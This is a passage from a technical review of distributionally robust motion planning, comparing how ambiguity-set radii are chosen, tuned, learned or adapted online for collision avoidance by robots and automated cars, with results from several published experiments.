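DR²-MPPI with ρ = 0 is the same controller without the correction, so comparing the two shows that the correction prevented collisions. In the roundabout, it cut the number of runs with a collision from 67 to 0 and raised the cost by 7%. In the drone tests, it cut the number of runs with a collision from 37 to 1 and raised the cost by 22%. Because the roundabout result comes from 100 runs, the true collision rate there could still be up to about 3%.

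In preliminary roundabout runs, making the robot more cautious by increasing the radius did not always reduce collisions. The collision rate went up and down at small radii, fell fairly consistently above about 0.04 m, and dropped below 5% near 0.08 m.

Beklaryan and colleagues also flew two physical Crazyflies around the same figure of eight in opposite directions, with four encounters per run. The forecast assumed that the other drone would keep a constant velocity and left out the effect of each drone's airflow on the other. DR²-MPPI had no collisions in five runs with ρ = 8.5 mm, a margin of 17 cm, but collided in three of five with ρ = 0.

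Five runs is a small sample, but the settings without a margin collided in 23 of 30 runs overall, so five collision-free runs in a row are unlikely to be luck. The radius used on hardware was almost six times the one chosen in simulation, so a radius tuned in a simulator may be much too small for a real robot.

### Comparison with a fixed margin

Adding ρ/δ to the loss in this bound has exactly the same effect as adding a safety margin of ρ/δ to the required clearance, as Beklaryan and colleagues point out. Their simulations cannot separate the effects of ρ and δ. They used ten forecast samples per obstacle and step, so the worst 5% is half a sample, and CVaR is the loss in the single worst sample. This holds for any δ up to 0.1, so within that range the two settings affect the robot only through ρ/δ, and choosing ρ by trial amounts to tuning the safety margin directly.

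At the same margin, RA-MPPI and DR²-MPPI add the same distance. Comparing them therefore isolates the other difference between them, which is how they combine and penalise the risks along a path. It does not measure the value of the ambiguity set. In this comparison, DR²-MPPI's cost was 27% lower than RA-MPPI's in the roundabout and 16% lower for the drones.

In the roundabout, DR²-MPPI probably achieved its lower cost by routinely entering the 1.88 m margin. Its closest distance to another vehicle averaged 0.77 m, compared with 1.98 m for RA-MPPI.

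The comparison also favours DR²-MPPI because Beklaryan and colleagues tuned the radius for that controller and then gave RA-MPPI the resulting margin. A margin of 0.8 m might have let RA-MPPI avoid collisions with less loss of performance, but they did not test it. The hardware experiment did not include RA-MPPI with a margin.

The theory gives a way to derive the margin from forecast error instead of guessing it or finding it through collisions. Suppose calibration on held-out data supports a radius of 0.5 cm for forecasts half a second ahead and 2 cm for forecasts two seconds ahead. With δ = 0.05, the margins are 10 cm and 40 cm. The controller in *Addressing Behavior Model Inaccuracies for Safe Motion Control in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2024) adjusts the radius in a related bound as the robot observes errors. Beklaryan and colleagues instead used a single constant radius in each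 experiment.

### When the worst case depends on the plan

An exact worst case can differ from a fixed margin when there are limits on where a person can go. Suppose a pedestrian walks behind a railing and the forecast puts them 0.6 m from the robot's path. With ρ = 5 cm and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1 m, so the planner rejects the path. But if the railing keeps the pedestrian at least 0.5 m from the path, no possible distribution leads to a collision, so an exact calculation that includes the railing accepts the path. On the open side of the pavement, the full margin still applies. Hakobyan and Yang note that their 2020 bound can be extended to restricted sets of outcomes.

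The extra clearance also depends on the type of safety rule. For a chance constraint, Chen and colleagues describe the exact worst case over a 1-Wasserstein ball around a set of samples. This worst case shifts samples into collision, starting with those that need the least movement, until the budget runs out. The robot's path determines which samples come first. The plan is safe if the δ share of samples nearest to a collision is, on average, at least ρ/δ away from one.

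This test is almost the same as DR²-MPPI's. They differ only when some samples already collide, because the chance constraint ignores how severe those collisions are. With 100 samples, δ = 0.05 and ρ = 1 cm, the five nearest samples must have an average clearance of at least 20 cm. If one overlaps the robot by 50 cm and the other four are 30 cm clear, the chance constraint counts the overlap as zero, so the average is 24 cm and the plan passes. DR²-MPPI's CVaR test counts the overlap as −50 cm, so the average is 14 cm and the plan fails. The exact chance constraint is also harder to compute. Chen and colleagues' version needs a yes-or-no variable for every sample, even for linear problems.

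A Wasserstein ball over whole trajectories raises a further problem, because it can include paths that no person would walk. Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested this on recorded pedestrians, with forecasts from a neural network called SocialGAN. The robot had to choose one 12-step plan without replanning, and its straight-line path always carried some predicted risk. They compared four planners on 200 tasks:

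| Planner | Collisions | Reached the goal | Average closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | 22 | 200 | 0.80 m |
| KL | 14 | 200 | 0.85 m |
| 2-Wasserstein | 34 | 142 | 1.02 m |
| Restricted to learned motion | 11 | 195 | 0.93 m |

The Wasserstein planner kept the greatest average distance but had the most collisions and often failed to reach the goal. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the planner moving each predicted path freely, which can break the patterns SocialGAN has learned about how people move and interact. The robot may then detour around a path that no one takes and meet a pedestrian on the way. Their own planner, in the last row, allows only worst-case paths that a neural network of a chosen type can generate, and uses a smoothed version of Wasserstein distance to limit how far those paths can be from the forecast.

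The fall in arrivals is too large to be chance, but the rise in collisions from 22 to 34 could be chance, especially as the 200 tasks came from only 50 recorded scenes. The search for a plan may also have contributed to the poor result, because it is non-convex and can settle on a bad route. DR²-MPPI doesn't construct worst-case paths, so it avoids the failure that Zhang and colleagues describe. It also doesn't use what the forecaster has learned about which errors are likely, and it adds the same clearance in every direction around a pedestrian.

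## How large should the set of distributions be?

With δ = 0.05, each centimetre added to the 1-Wasserstein radius ρ requires the robot to keep another 20 cm of clearance, so the choice of ρ largely determines how the robot behaves. If ρ is too small, the set leaves out the true distribution and the guarantee no longer holds, but too large a value makes the robot take long detours or find no acceptable plan. Designers choose ρ by trial and error, calculate it from the amount of data, or let the robot adjust it as it observes forecast errors.

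### Tuning by trial

Most designers tune the size of the set. According to *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026), all known sampling-based planners with Wasserstein sets treat the radius as a tuning parameter, probably because finding a radius with a formal guarantee takes so much data and computation. Beklaryan and colleagues, for example, ran 100 simulations at each radius they tried.

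*Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) starts with a certified bound on the radius ρ, then adjusts ρ to balance caution against performance in simulation. If the adjustment takes ρ below the bound, the certificate no longer applies. In *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets*, Sun, Cescon and colleagues (2026) leave the size of the set to the designer. They prove that the controller meets its CVaR limits under every distribution in the set, but the proof doesn't establish whether the set is large enough.

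Testing a radius by trial gives the designer a measured collision rate. After k runs without a collision, the true rate is below about 3/k with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 collision-free runs, and ruling out one above 10⁻⁸ takes about 300 million. These runs have to be separate from the ones used to choose the radius, because if a designer tries ten radii and keeps the one with the fewest collisions, its low count is probably partly luck. This bound also holds only for conditions like those in the test.

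Measuring the closest distance to an obstacle takes fewer runs, since every run gives a useful number. In simulations with one or two moving obstacles, *Distributionally Robust Safe Motion Planning with Contextual Information* (2025) found that this distance grew with the radius. But distance is an imperfect measure of safety. In Zhang and colleagues' pedestrian test, the planner with the greatest average distance also had the most collisions.

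As the earlier pedestrian example showed, a tuned radius can work well even if the set excludes the true distribution. A designer who requires the set to contain it usually has to accept a larger radius and a more cautious robot.

### Counting a driver's decisions

The calculation is simplest when a person chooses from a short list of decisions. *Learning-Based Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control for Adaptive Cruise Control* (Schuurmans, Katriniok et al., 2020) treats the driver ahead as being in one of M modes, such as accelerating or braking hard. The driver may switch modes every half second, with probabilities that depend only on the current mode. The car's behaviour in each mode is known, and the controller learns the switching probabilities by counting observed transitions.

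For each mode, the ambiguity set contains every distribution whose probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by at most ρ in total, adding up the absolute differences. If n of the observed decisions started from that mode, the radius is

ρ = √(2 ln(1/β)/n) + √(2(M − 1)/(πn)) + 4 √M (M − 1)^(1/4) / n^(3/4).

With this radius, the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β. Any probability added to one mode has to come from the others, so no mode's probability can differ from its estimate by more than ρ/2. The table applies the formula to four modes with β = 0.05.

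| Decisions observed from a mode | ρ | Largest error allowed in one probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.08 | no limit |
| 100 | 0.72 | 36 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 9 points |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 2.4 points |

Two distributions can differ by at most 2 in total, so the set contains every distribution until the controller has seen about 20 decisions from a mode. The controller stays uncertain longest about modes that drivers rarely enter. Before one test, Schuurmans and colleagues gave the controller 5,000 simulated decisions. The formula then limits the error to about 4 points for the lead car's most common mode, which had about 3,900 observations, and to 21 points for its rarest, which had about 250.

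The planner then requires the worst CVaR over the set to be at most zero. The set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β, and if it does, the constraint holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The overall probability that the constraint holds is therefore at least (1 − δ)(1 − β). Schuurmans and colleagues set both δ and β to 0.05, which gives 90.25%. They compared this controller with an ordinary one that treats the learned frequencies as exact and uses δ = 0.1. About half of the robust controller's permitted probability of violating the constraint thus covers the chance that its set excludes the true distribution.

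Börve and colleagues' road-crossing experiment has no planner that uses the learned probabilities without a set, but this comparison includes one. All the drivers were simulated. In 100 runs without prior data, the robust controller behaved just like one that plans for every possible decision. When it had data on 5,000 decisions in advance, its costs came close to those of the ordinary controller.

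A second test forced the lead car to brake so hard that its speed halved every half second. With very little prior data, the ordinary controller found no acceptable plan at some point in 38% of runs, and it needed 5,000 observed decisions to bring this to zero. The robust controller always found a plan. The ordinary controller probably failed because the lead car switched from its two most common modes to hard braking with a probability of only 0.001. A sample of 1,000 decisions from those modes has a 37% chance of containing no such switch, in which case the ordinary controller gives hard braking no weight in its CVaR limit.

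The ordinary controller uses the same algorithm, but with a higher δ and with each set reduced to a single estimate. Both controllers consider every possible sequence of decisions, including those with an estimated probability of zero, and end each plan in a state from which the car can always stay safe. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that if such a controller has a plan now, it will also have one at the next step, as long as each new set lies inside the previous one. The ordinary controller would meet this condition only if it stopped updating its estimates. A controller that fails to find a plan may still avoid a crash.

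The robust controller meets the condition by discarding any update that would add distributions to the set. This suits a driver whose habits never change, but if the driver becomes tired or impatient, the set cannot grow to cover the new behaviour.

Schuurmans and Patrinos (2021), in *A General Framework for Learning-Based Distributionally Robust MPC of Markov Jump Systems*, extend the approach to a broader class of systems that switch between modes. *Safe, Learning-Based MPC for Highway Driving under Lane-Change Uncertainty* (2022) applies it to motorway traffic, where the modes are the lanes a driver may be heading for and the controller becomes less cautious as it collects observations of a vehicle. However, observing one vehicle for 30 seconds, at two observations per second, yields only 60 observations. With four modes, the cruise-control formula still allows an error of 49 points, even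 if all 60 observations come from the same mode. A useful set therefore has to draw on data from many drivers, who may not all behave alike.

### Learning decisions that depend on the situation

Counting also doesn't account for how the robot's behaviour affects drivers. Suppose drivers fail to yield in 5% of encounters overall, but in 8% of those where the robot approaches slowly. With two possible decisions, the counting formula excludes an error of three percentage points after about 4,300 observations. The set is then valid for the average encounter but leaves out the true probability for slow approaches. Börve, Murgovski and colleagues object to the counting approach for this reason in *Safe Interactive Motion Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Optimal Control*. The approach assumes that a driver's next decision depends only on the driver's previous one, so it cannot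 represent two road users responding to each other.

For the road crossing, Börve and colleagues therefore learn a probability p̂(y|x) for each decision y in a situation x. The situation is the times at which the two cars would reach the crossing, and the decision is to brake or drive on. They fit the model by minimising the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p̂(y|x) over the observed decisions. The cross-entropy is high when the model gives a low probability to what drivers did.

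Even the true probabilities have some cross-entropy, because drivers' decisions are partly random. The excess over that minimum satisfies

E[−log p̂(y|x)] − E[−log p(y|x)] = average over x of D(p(·|x)‖p̂(·|x)),

where p is the true distribution and D is relative entropy. A limit on the excess is therefore also a limit on the average relative entropy between truth and forecast. Learning theory provides such a limit without requiring anyone to know p. With a probability of at least 1 − β, the excess after n observations is at most

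r = (BR/√n) (2 + √(2 ln(2/β))),

where B limits the size of the situation's numbers and R the size of the model's parameters.

The planner needs a radius for its current situation, not for the average one. If the average relative entropy is at most r, the relative entropy can exceed ρ in at most a fraction r/ρ of situations, since a larger fraction would push the average above r. The set with radius ρ therefore contains the true distribution with probability at least (1 − r/ρ)(1 − β). Börve and colleagues choose ρ = √r, which shrinks as data accumulate, while the guaranteed probability rises towards 1 − β.

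The planner uses this set at every branching point of its decision tree and passes the worst expected costs back towards the present. With two decisions at each of six one-second steps, the tree has 63 branching points and 64 possible endings.

The first three calculated columns below use these formulas with BR = 18, as in the simulation, and β = 0.05 as an illustration. Börve and colleagues do not report these calculated values. The last two columns are their simulation results.

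| Decisions observed | Limit on excess, r | KL radius, ρ | Guaranteed chance of containing the truth | Expected cost | Safety distance violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, worst-case planning | – | – | – | 188.55 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 2.68 | outside valid range | none | 45.32 | about 0% |
| 1 million | 0.085 | 0.29 | 67% | 30.50 | 0.12% |
| 1 billion | 0.0027 | 0.052 | 90% | 24.36 | 1.22% |
| True probabilities known | – | 0 | – | 18.85 | 2.92% |

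The formula for the radius is valid only when r is at most 1, which requires about 7,200 decisions. The largest reduction in the experiment, from 188.55 to 45.32, therefore has no guarantee under these assumptions. Even with a million decisions, the guarantee allows a one-in-three chance that the set excludes the true distribution.

These sets are also wide. A KL radius of 0.29 around a forecast of 5% includes probabilities up to 28%, and the radius after a billion decisions still includes probabilities up to 13%. Because ρ shrinks with the fourth root of n, halving ρ takes 16 times as much data.

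Most of this width comes from the proof rather than from difficulty in learning the model. The model here has the right form and two unknown numbers, so by standard large-sample theory its average excess after n decisions is about 1/n. After a million decisions that is one millionth, and the bound of 0.085 is about 85,000 times larger. The bound has to hold for any distribution of situations within the limits, including awkward ones. The workshop version of the method uses a different bound, which gives 0.080, so changing the constants helps very little. A bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/n would help much more.

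The simulated violation rate was 1.22%, far below the guaranteed limit. If a set has a 90% chance of containing the true probabilities and the planner allows violations in 10% of cases, that limit is about 19%, even for a plan with a single branching point. Part of the gap arises because the planner adds up the probabilities of a violation at every point in the tree, so it counts an encounter several times if the cars stay too close for several seconds. For the same reason, even the planner with the true probabilities had a violation rate of only 2.92%, although it allowed 10%.

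### What the data-based guarantees assume

The observations have to be independent. A thousand decisions from ten commuters at one junction contain less information than a thousand from different drivers, but the formula counts them equally. For this reason, Börve and colleagues learn offline from recordings of people who meet another vehicle in a particular type of encounter. If the car learned from its own encounters, its earlier decisions would affect the data it collected later.

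The model must also be able to represent the driver's true behaviour. In the simulation it could, because the simulated driver followed the same formula as the learner. Real drivers may not follow any formula the designer has chosen. If they don't, more data brings the model closer to the best approximation the formula allows, but the radius keeps shrinking until the set excludes the true distribution. A loose bound on the model's error delays this. A tighter bound would reduce unnecessary caution when the formula is correct, but would exclude the true distribution sooner when it is not.

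The limits B and R also have to be right. In the simulation, R was √18, exactly the size of the true parameters. A designer who didn't know them would need a larger R, which would make the set wider. B causes a more practical problem, because a car that has almost stopped short of the crossing has a nearly infinite arrival time, which puts its situation outside any fixed limit.

Finally, the guarantee is an average over situations. Even after a billion decisions, the relative entropy can exceed the radius in up to 5% of situations, and those may be the encounters in which both cars arrive together and an error matters most. The average is also over situations as they occurred in the data, but a planner that optimises its path may steer towards unusual ones, including ones where the forecast is too optimistic. The formula covers one situation drawn at random, whereas the plan depends on 63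 branching points that the planner partly chooses.

Researchers have derived similar guarantees for Wasserstein balls. *Learn-To-Propagate* calculates a radius from independent samples at a chosen confidence level, even when disturbances are unbounded. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* constructs a set that contains, with a chosen confidence, the distribution of the robot's state at all future times, and the set shrinks as the number of samples grows. Both methods concern disturbances to the robot's own motion, which an engineer can measure repeatedly. A pedestrian walks through a particular situation only once, so the robot gets one sample from each distribution it has to forecast.

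Forecasting whole paths increases the data requirement. When there are d numbers to predict and d is at least 3, the Wasserstein distance between n samples and the distribution they came from generally shrinks only as n^(−1/d). A path of 12 positions on the ground has 24 numbers, so halving the distance can take 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many samples. Treating each future moment separately reduces d to 2, but the set then contains no information about how a person's successive positions are related.

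### Adjusting the radius from observed errors

A robot can also compare its forecast with what people do and widen the set when the two differ. In *Addressing Behavior Model Inaccuracies for Safe Motion Control in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*, Sung, Kim and Hovakimyan do this with a controller called SIED-MPC, which works with any model that predicts another vehicle's control inputs, such as acceleration and steering.

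Every 0.1 seconds, the controller predicts where the other car should be if the model is right and compares this with noisy measurements of the car's position, heading and speed. From the difference, it estimates Δ, the gap between the inputs the car actually used and those the model predicted. It chooses the estimate with the smallest random error among those that are right on average, and uses it to correct its estimate of the car's current position and motion.

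Next, the controller turns the last m gaps into a score:

F = √( (1/m) Σ Δᵀ C⁻¹ Δ ),

where the matrix C describes the uncertainty in each estimated gap. Dividing by C means that a gap counts for more when the measurements are precise enough to show that it is real. Sung and colleagues use m = 30, which covers three seconds. The radius is then

ρ = ρ_max tanh(τF).

The function tanh is zero at zero and levels off at one, so the radius never exceeds ρ_max, and τ sets how quickly it approaches that limit. The planner requires

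μ + σ √((1 − δ)/δ) + ρ/√δ ≤ 0

at every future step, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the forecast loss. The first two terms are the same as in Summers's moment-based rule, and the last is the correction for a 2-Wasserstein ball. With δ = 0.15, the value in the experiment, σ has a factor of 2.4 and ρ a factor of 2.6.

The loss in the experiment is minus the squared distance between the two cars' centres, so the radius ρ is in square metres. Its maximum is 5. If the forecast position has a standard deviation of 1 m, the required distance is 4.8 m at ρ = 0 and 6.7 m at ρ = 5. The radius has less effect on the required distance for forecasts further ahead, because the published noise settings add at least 1 m² to the position variance at every step. One second ahead, the required distance is at least 15.1 m at ρ = 0 and 15.9 m at ρ = 5.

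Sung and colleagues tested the controller in CARLA, a driving simulator, without human drivers. The automated car had to turn left at a junction. The model predicted that another car would keep its steering and speed constant, but that car turned left too. They ran each controller 20 times.

| Controller | Runs without a collision | Average cost | Extra computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MPC | 0 of 20 | – | – |
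| Robust MPC, radius fixed at 5 | 15 of 20 | 3,714 | 150% |
| SIED-MPC, adjustable radius | 20 of 20 | 295 | 40% |

Too large a set can cause collisions as well as delay. The controller with the largest radius was not the safest, because its constraints sometimes left no acceptable plan or kept the solver from finishing in time, and the car then had no good command to carry out.

The adjustable radius may not account for all of the improvement. SIED-MPC also used the new method of estimating the other car's motion, while the other two controllers used a standard filter that misjudged that car's heading and speed during the turn. Testing the new estimates with a fixed radius would have separated the two effects. With 20 runs per controller, a difference of five collisions would also arise by chance about one time in twenty.

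The ordinary controller is an even weaker baseline. It requires the loss to be at most zero, but the loss is minus a squared distance, which is never positive, so the constraint as published is always satisfied. Unless the software included a safety distance that the paper omits, this controller had no collision avoidance.

SIED-MPC's constraint limits the CVaR of the loss if the true distribution of the loss is within ρ of the forecast, but the method doesn't guarantee that it is. Sung and colleagues contrast their method with setting the radius by rule of thumb, yet they chose ρ_max and τ by hand. The score measures errors in steering and acceleration over the past three seconds, and the tanh curve converts these into an allowance for error in future positions without a derivation to justify the conversion.

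Random measurement error makes the estimated gaps non-zero even when the model is perfect. With two inputs and correctly specified noise, F then averages about 1.4. At τ = 1, the published setting, this already gives a radius of 4.4 out of a maximum of 5. A smaller τ would leave more room to widen the radius.

### The delay before the set widens

The robot can widen the set only after the model has started to fail. Suppose τ = 0.3, which gives a radius of 2.0 while the model is right. The other car then starts a turn that puts each gap five standard deviations from zero. Because the score is an average over three seconds, the radius reaches 3.2 after half a second, 3.7 after one second and 4.6 after three. At 10 m/s, the other car travels 5 m in the first half second.

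The radius also falls with a delay, and in this example it is still 3.7 two seconds after a long turn ends. Shortening the memory to one second would make the set grow and shrink faster, but random errors would also change its size more. For safety, it helps that the radius rises quickly at first and falls slowly.

Some errors appear too late for online adjustment to help. A driver who is about to run a red light may behave exactly as predicted until the predicted start of braking, and by then the automated car may already have entered the junction. Online adjustment works best for errors that persist, such as when a driver brakes later than most at every junction, because early evidence helps with later encounters. A designer could also set a minimum radius from recorded data and let errors observed online only increase the radius from there, so that the robot has some protection before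 it observes any errors.

After a prediction error, SIED-MPC corrects its estimate of where the other car is now, but still predicts the next five seconds with the unchanged behaviour model. If a car has been turning for a second, the planner still predicts that it will hold its steering, so the wider set has to cover the difference in every direction. Correcting the forecast by the recent error might achieve the same safety with a smaller set, at least while the turn continues.

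Other methods try to widen the set before an error occurs. In *DRO-EDL-MPC* (Ham and Ahn, 2025), a neural network estimates its own uncertainty about what it perceives, and the set widens when the network's confidence is low. In CARLA, the controller drove efficiently when confidence was high and cautiously when it was low. This avoids the delay only if the network's confidence falls when its errors grow. In an unfamiliar scene, the confidence estimates of the pedestrian forecaster DSTIGCN deteriorated much more than its accuracy. *CoCoNav* (2026) relies on observed errors instead, using conformal prediction to adjust regions around people's predicted positions and limit how often people fall outside them in the long run.

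*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a model to predict the radius from the current conditions. The target is a high quantile of the forecast error e, scaled by the predicted spread. Training uses the pinball loss. At the 95% level, this loss is 0.95 for each unit by which the radius falls short of the error and 0.05 for each unit by which the radius exceeds the error, so the average loss is lowest when 95% of errors are below the radius. Other terms in the training objective keep the radius from growing too large or collapsing, and reward good decisions.

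A robot could use a larger radius of this kind near a school gate than on an empty pavement, even before anyone does anything unexpected. But the radius is itself a learned forecast and can be wrong in a new place. It also doesn't measure a distance between distributions, because the method counts any difference between where a person ends up and the forecast's mean as error, even when the forecast's probabilities are exactly right. A planner that already allows for the forecast's spread would then allow for the same randomness twice.

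## What happens when people react to the robot?

The guarantee of distributionally robust planning holds only if the ambiguity set contains the true distribution. When people react to the robot, that distribution depends on what the robot does. A pedestrian may slow down for a robot that keeps going and walk in front of one that hesitates, so each plan u has its own true distribution P*(u). A forecast that does not account for the plan averages over the interactions in the training data, and an ambiguity set centred on that forecast can fail to contain P*(u) for the plan the robot chooses.

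### Fixed sets and sets that move

At the junction, crossing costs 100 if the other driver fails to yield, and waiting always costs 8. Suppose drivers fail to yield in 2% of encounters when the automated car approaches quickly and in 8% when it approaches slowly. If the training data contain equal numbers of fast and slow approaches, a forecast that doesn't depend on the car's plan puts the probability of failing to yield at 5%. With ρ = 0.01, the set runs from 4% to 6% and contains neither true probability. The planner then computes a worst-case cost of 6 for crossing slowly, although the true expected cost is 8.

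A fixed set has to be wide enough for every plan the robot might choose. Covering both approaches with one percentage point to spare takes ρ = 0.04. Crossing then has a worst-case cost of 9 at either speed, so the car always waits. The alternative is to let the set depend on the plan:

min over u of max over P in 𝒜(u) of E_P[J(u, ξ)].

If the centre of the set is 2% for a brisk approach and 8% for a slow one, a radius of 0.01 is enough. The worst-case cost is 3 for crossing briskly and 9 for crossing slowly, so the car crosses briskly. The sets in Börve and colleagues' simulated crossing move in this way because the probability that the driver brakes depends on the states of both cars.

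A moving set requires a model of how people respond to the robot, and a model learned from ordinary traffic recordings can get that response wrong. Human drivers slow down when they see that another car is not going to stop. In the recordings, approaching slowly would therefore be correlated with the other car failing to yield, even if the slow approach never caused the failure. A planner that treated this correlation as cause and effect might speed up to make another driver yield, with no effect on that driver.

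Moving sets also make planning harder to compute. The expected cost is a sum of probabilities multiplied by costs. Wang and colleagues point out that when the probabilities depend on the plan, the problem is generally non-convex even if every cost is convex. In their simulated corridor, a general-purpose solver took an average of 285 seconds to minimise the expected cost of one 20-step plan. Their method, which solves a series of convex approximations, took 60 seconds for a cautious version of the problem.

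### Two opposite errors

In a left turn across oncoming traffic, a planner can expect too little or too much cooperation from the other driver. In *Contingencies from Observations*, Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021) simulated such a turn in CARLA, with an oncoming car that may or may not yield. The best plan is to enter the junction, watch how the other car responds, and complete the turn only if it yields. They compared a planner that can do this with two that commit to a single path.

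The "underconfident" planner ignores its own influence on the other car. It always waits outside the junction until the other car has passed, because that is the only path that is safe whether or not the other car yields. The "overconfident" planner chooses both cars' paths, as though it controlled both. It tries to turn quickly every time and has a near-collision whenever the other car does not yield.

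Rhinehart and colleagues also tested overtaking and right turns. Each cell of the table shows how many of 30 runs reached the goal and, after the slash, how many did so as quickly as an expert and without a near-collision.

| Planner | Left turns | Overtaking | Right turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 30 / 0 | 30 / 0 | 30 / 0 |
| Overconfident | 30 / 9 | 29 / 12 | 23 / 9 |
| Adapts to the response | 29 / 28 | 27 / 27 | 27 / 27 |

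None of these planners used an ambiguity set. Adding one to the overconfident planner could rule out the reckless turn, because the worst case would include a driver who does not yield. But it would only make the underconfident planner more likely to wait, which in extreme form is the "freezing robot" problem. The best plan has to branch according to what the other driver does, and an ambiguity set alone does not produce such a plan.

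The simulated drivers made the same kind of scripted decisions that generated the training data, so the learned model of their reactions was probably close to correct. The experiment is good evidence that an accurate model of reactions helps, but it doesn't test what happens when the model is wrong.

Wang and colleagues can switch their planner from pessimistic to optimistic by reversing the sign of the risk parameter θ. This replaces the imaginary opponent in the usual entropic risk, who makes bad outcomes for the robot more likely, with a helper who makes good ones more likely. As θ grows in size, the optimistic planner comes to plan as if the person will do whatever suits the robot best. In ten simulated runs per setting, the optimistic robot kept closer to its target speed but passed closer to the person.

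### Building the set from past reactions

In *Distributionally Robust Safe Motion Planning with Contextual Information*, Rahaman, Kumari and Hota construct a set whose centre moves with the robot car's plan. They start from simulated examples, each of which pairs a context with an outcome. The context z contains the current positions of both vehicles and the robot car's movements over the next few steps. The outcome is the other vehicle's position at the end of those steps. For a new plan, a formula gives each example j a weight βⱼ(z):

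β(z) = (K + mλI)⁻¹ k(z).

The vector k(z) measures how similar the new context is to each of the m examples, K measures how similar the examples are to one another, I is the identity matrix, and λ smooths the result. The predicted position is the weighted sum of the recorded positions. When the planner tries a different path, the weights change, and so does the predicted position. Because the formula is explicit, the solver can account for this effect as it searches, which is harder with a neural network.

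The ambiguity set contains every distribution within ρ of the weighted examples, measured by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The MMD between two distributions is the distance between two surfaces, each made by replacing every possible position with a smooth bump and averaging the bumps according to their probabilities. With the usual scaling, the MMD is at most √2, about 1.41.

The planner requires the worst CVaR over this set to be at most zero. It has to find a number t, a constant g₀ and a smooth function g that satisfy

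g₀ + Σ βⱼ(z) gⱼ + ρ‖g‖ ≤ tδ and max(0, Zⱼ + t) ≤ g₀ + gⱼ for every example j.

Here Zⱼ is the loss if the other vehicle is at recorded position j, gⱼ is the value of g there, and ‖g‖ is larger when g is large or varies sharply. The second condition keeps g₀ + g above the excess loss at every recorded position. The first limits the weighted average of g₀ + g, with ρ‖g‖ as the allowance for error in the forecast.

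This is an approximation, because g₀ + g only has to stay above the excess loss at the other vehicle's recorded positions. The imaginary opponent can therefore only shift probability among those positions. Rahaman and colleagues show fits with eight examples per step. If ρ is large enough to allow any distribution over the eight, the robot has to keep clear of all of them, and the weights that made the set depend on the plan no longer have any effect.

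Eight examples are also very few for estimating the radius from data. For independent samples from one distribution, the standard bound at 95% confidence gives ρ = 1.22, close to the maximum. Rahaman and colleagues call this bound conservative and use a smaller estimate based on resampling. They also searched for the training examples that gave the best fit, so those examples are not the independent sample the bound assumes.

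In the simulations, the robot car came up behind a slower vehicle. In the training data, that vehicle changed lane to avoid a collision. In the tests, it either cooperated, ignored the robot car or tried to provoke a collision by changing its speed by twice as much as the robot car did. If the robot car braked, the vehicle ahead braked harder. The empirical MMD between cooperative and neutral behaviour was 0.62, and between cooperative and adversarial behaviour it was 1.67, compared with less than 0.001 between two samples of the same behaviour. (Since 1.67 is above the maximum, these are probably squared distances.)

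Each planner made 25 runs per scenario. With a constant-velocity forecast, the closest distance to the other vehicle was near the required minimum. The contextual forecast alone increased this distance slightly, and adding the set increased it further. In one run against a vehicle that ignored the robot car, the constant-velocity planner collided, the contextual planner barely avoided a collision, and the robust planner changed lanes much earlier.

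These comparisons show the effect of adding context and then of adding a set. They do not include a robust planner with a fixed set, so they don't show that a moving set is better than a fixed one of the same size. The robust planner needed much more computing time than the other two, and that time grew roughly in proportion to the number of examples.

### Detecting a reaction while driving

Another approach keeps the ordinary forecast and adds caution when a vehicle stops behaving as predicted. Prashar's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents* (2024), combines a KL set with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set the size of the region around each predicted position.

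Prashar first collected 4,891 forecast errors from nuScenes, a set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, and found the region size that contains 80% of them. While driving, the controller compares its earlier predictions with each vehicle's current position and flags the vehicle if the error exceeds a threshold. On unaltered recordings, it should flag about 20% of cases. With the 80% region as the threshold, it flagged only 17%, so Prashar used a lower threshold that gives less weight to very large errors, and the controller then flagged 21%.

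The controller then needs to know how much larger the errors of a flagged vehicle could be. It can't estimate a distribution from a single track, so it multiplies the recorded errors by

1 / (1 − 0.2 exp(−d²/128)),

where d is the distance to the vehicle in metres. The factor is 1.25 when the vehicles touch, 1.14 at 8 m and 1.01 at 20 m. An estimate of the relative entropy between the enlarged errors and the original ones gives ρ.

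Finally, the controller enlarges the region so that it still contains 80% of errors under every distribution in the KL ball. Apart from a small correction for sample size, the new region has to contain a share β of the recorded errors, where

0.8 log(0.8/β) + 0.2 log(0.2/(1 − β)) = ρ.

β is 87% with ρ = 0.02 and 96.5% with ρ = 0.2. In the tests, the average for flagged vehicles was also about 87%.

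Prashar tested the method in BITS, a simulator where learned driving policies control the other vehicles and can respond to the robot car. To produce unfamiliar behaviour, Prashar changed the other vehicles' speeds by up to 20% and added new vehicles every four seconds. "Failure" is the share of time steps in which the robot car was in a collision or off the road.

| Planner | Errors inside the region | Average closest distance | Failure |
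|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 80% regions | 70% | 0.27 m | 22% |
| Adaptive, standard threshold | 78% | 0.39 m | 19.3% |
| Adaptive, lower threshold | 77% | 0.39 m | 16% |
| 99% regions at all times | 93% | 0.43 m | 24% |

The adaptive planners recovered most of the lost coverage. The always-cautious planner failed most often, partly because its large regions left no room between vehicles and it drove off the road. But a car that is in a collision or off the road 16% of the time is far from safe. It is also unclear how much of the difference in failures is due to chance.

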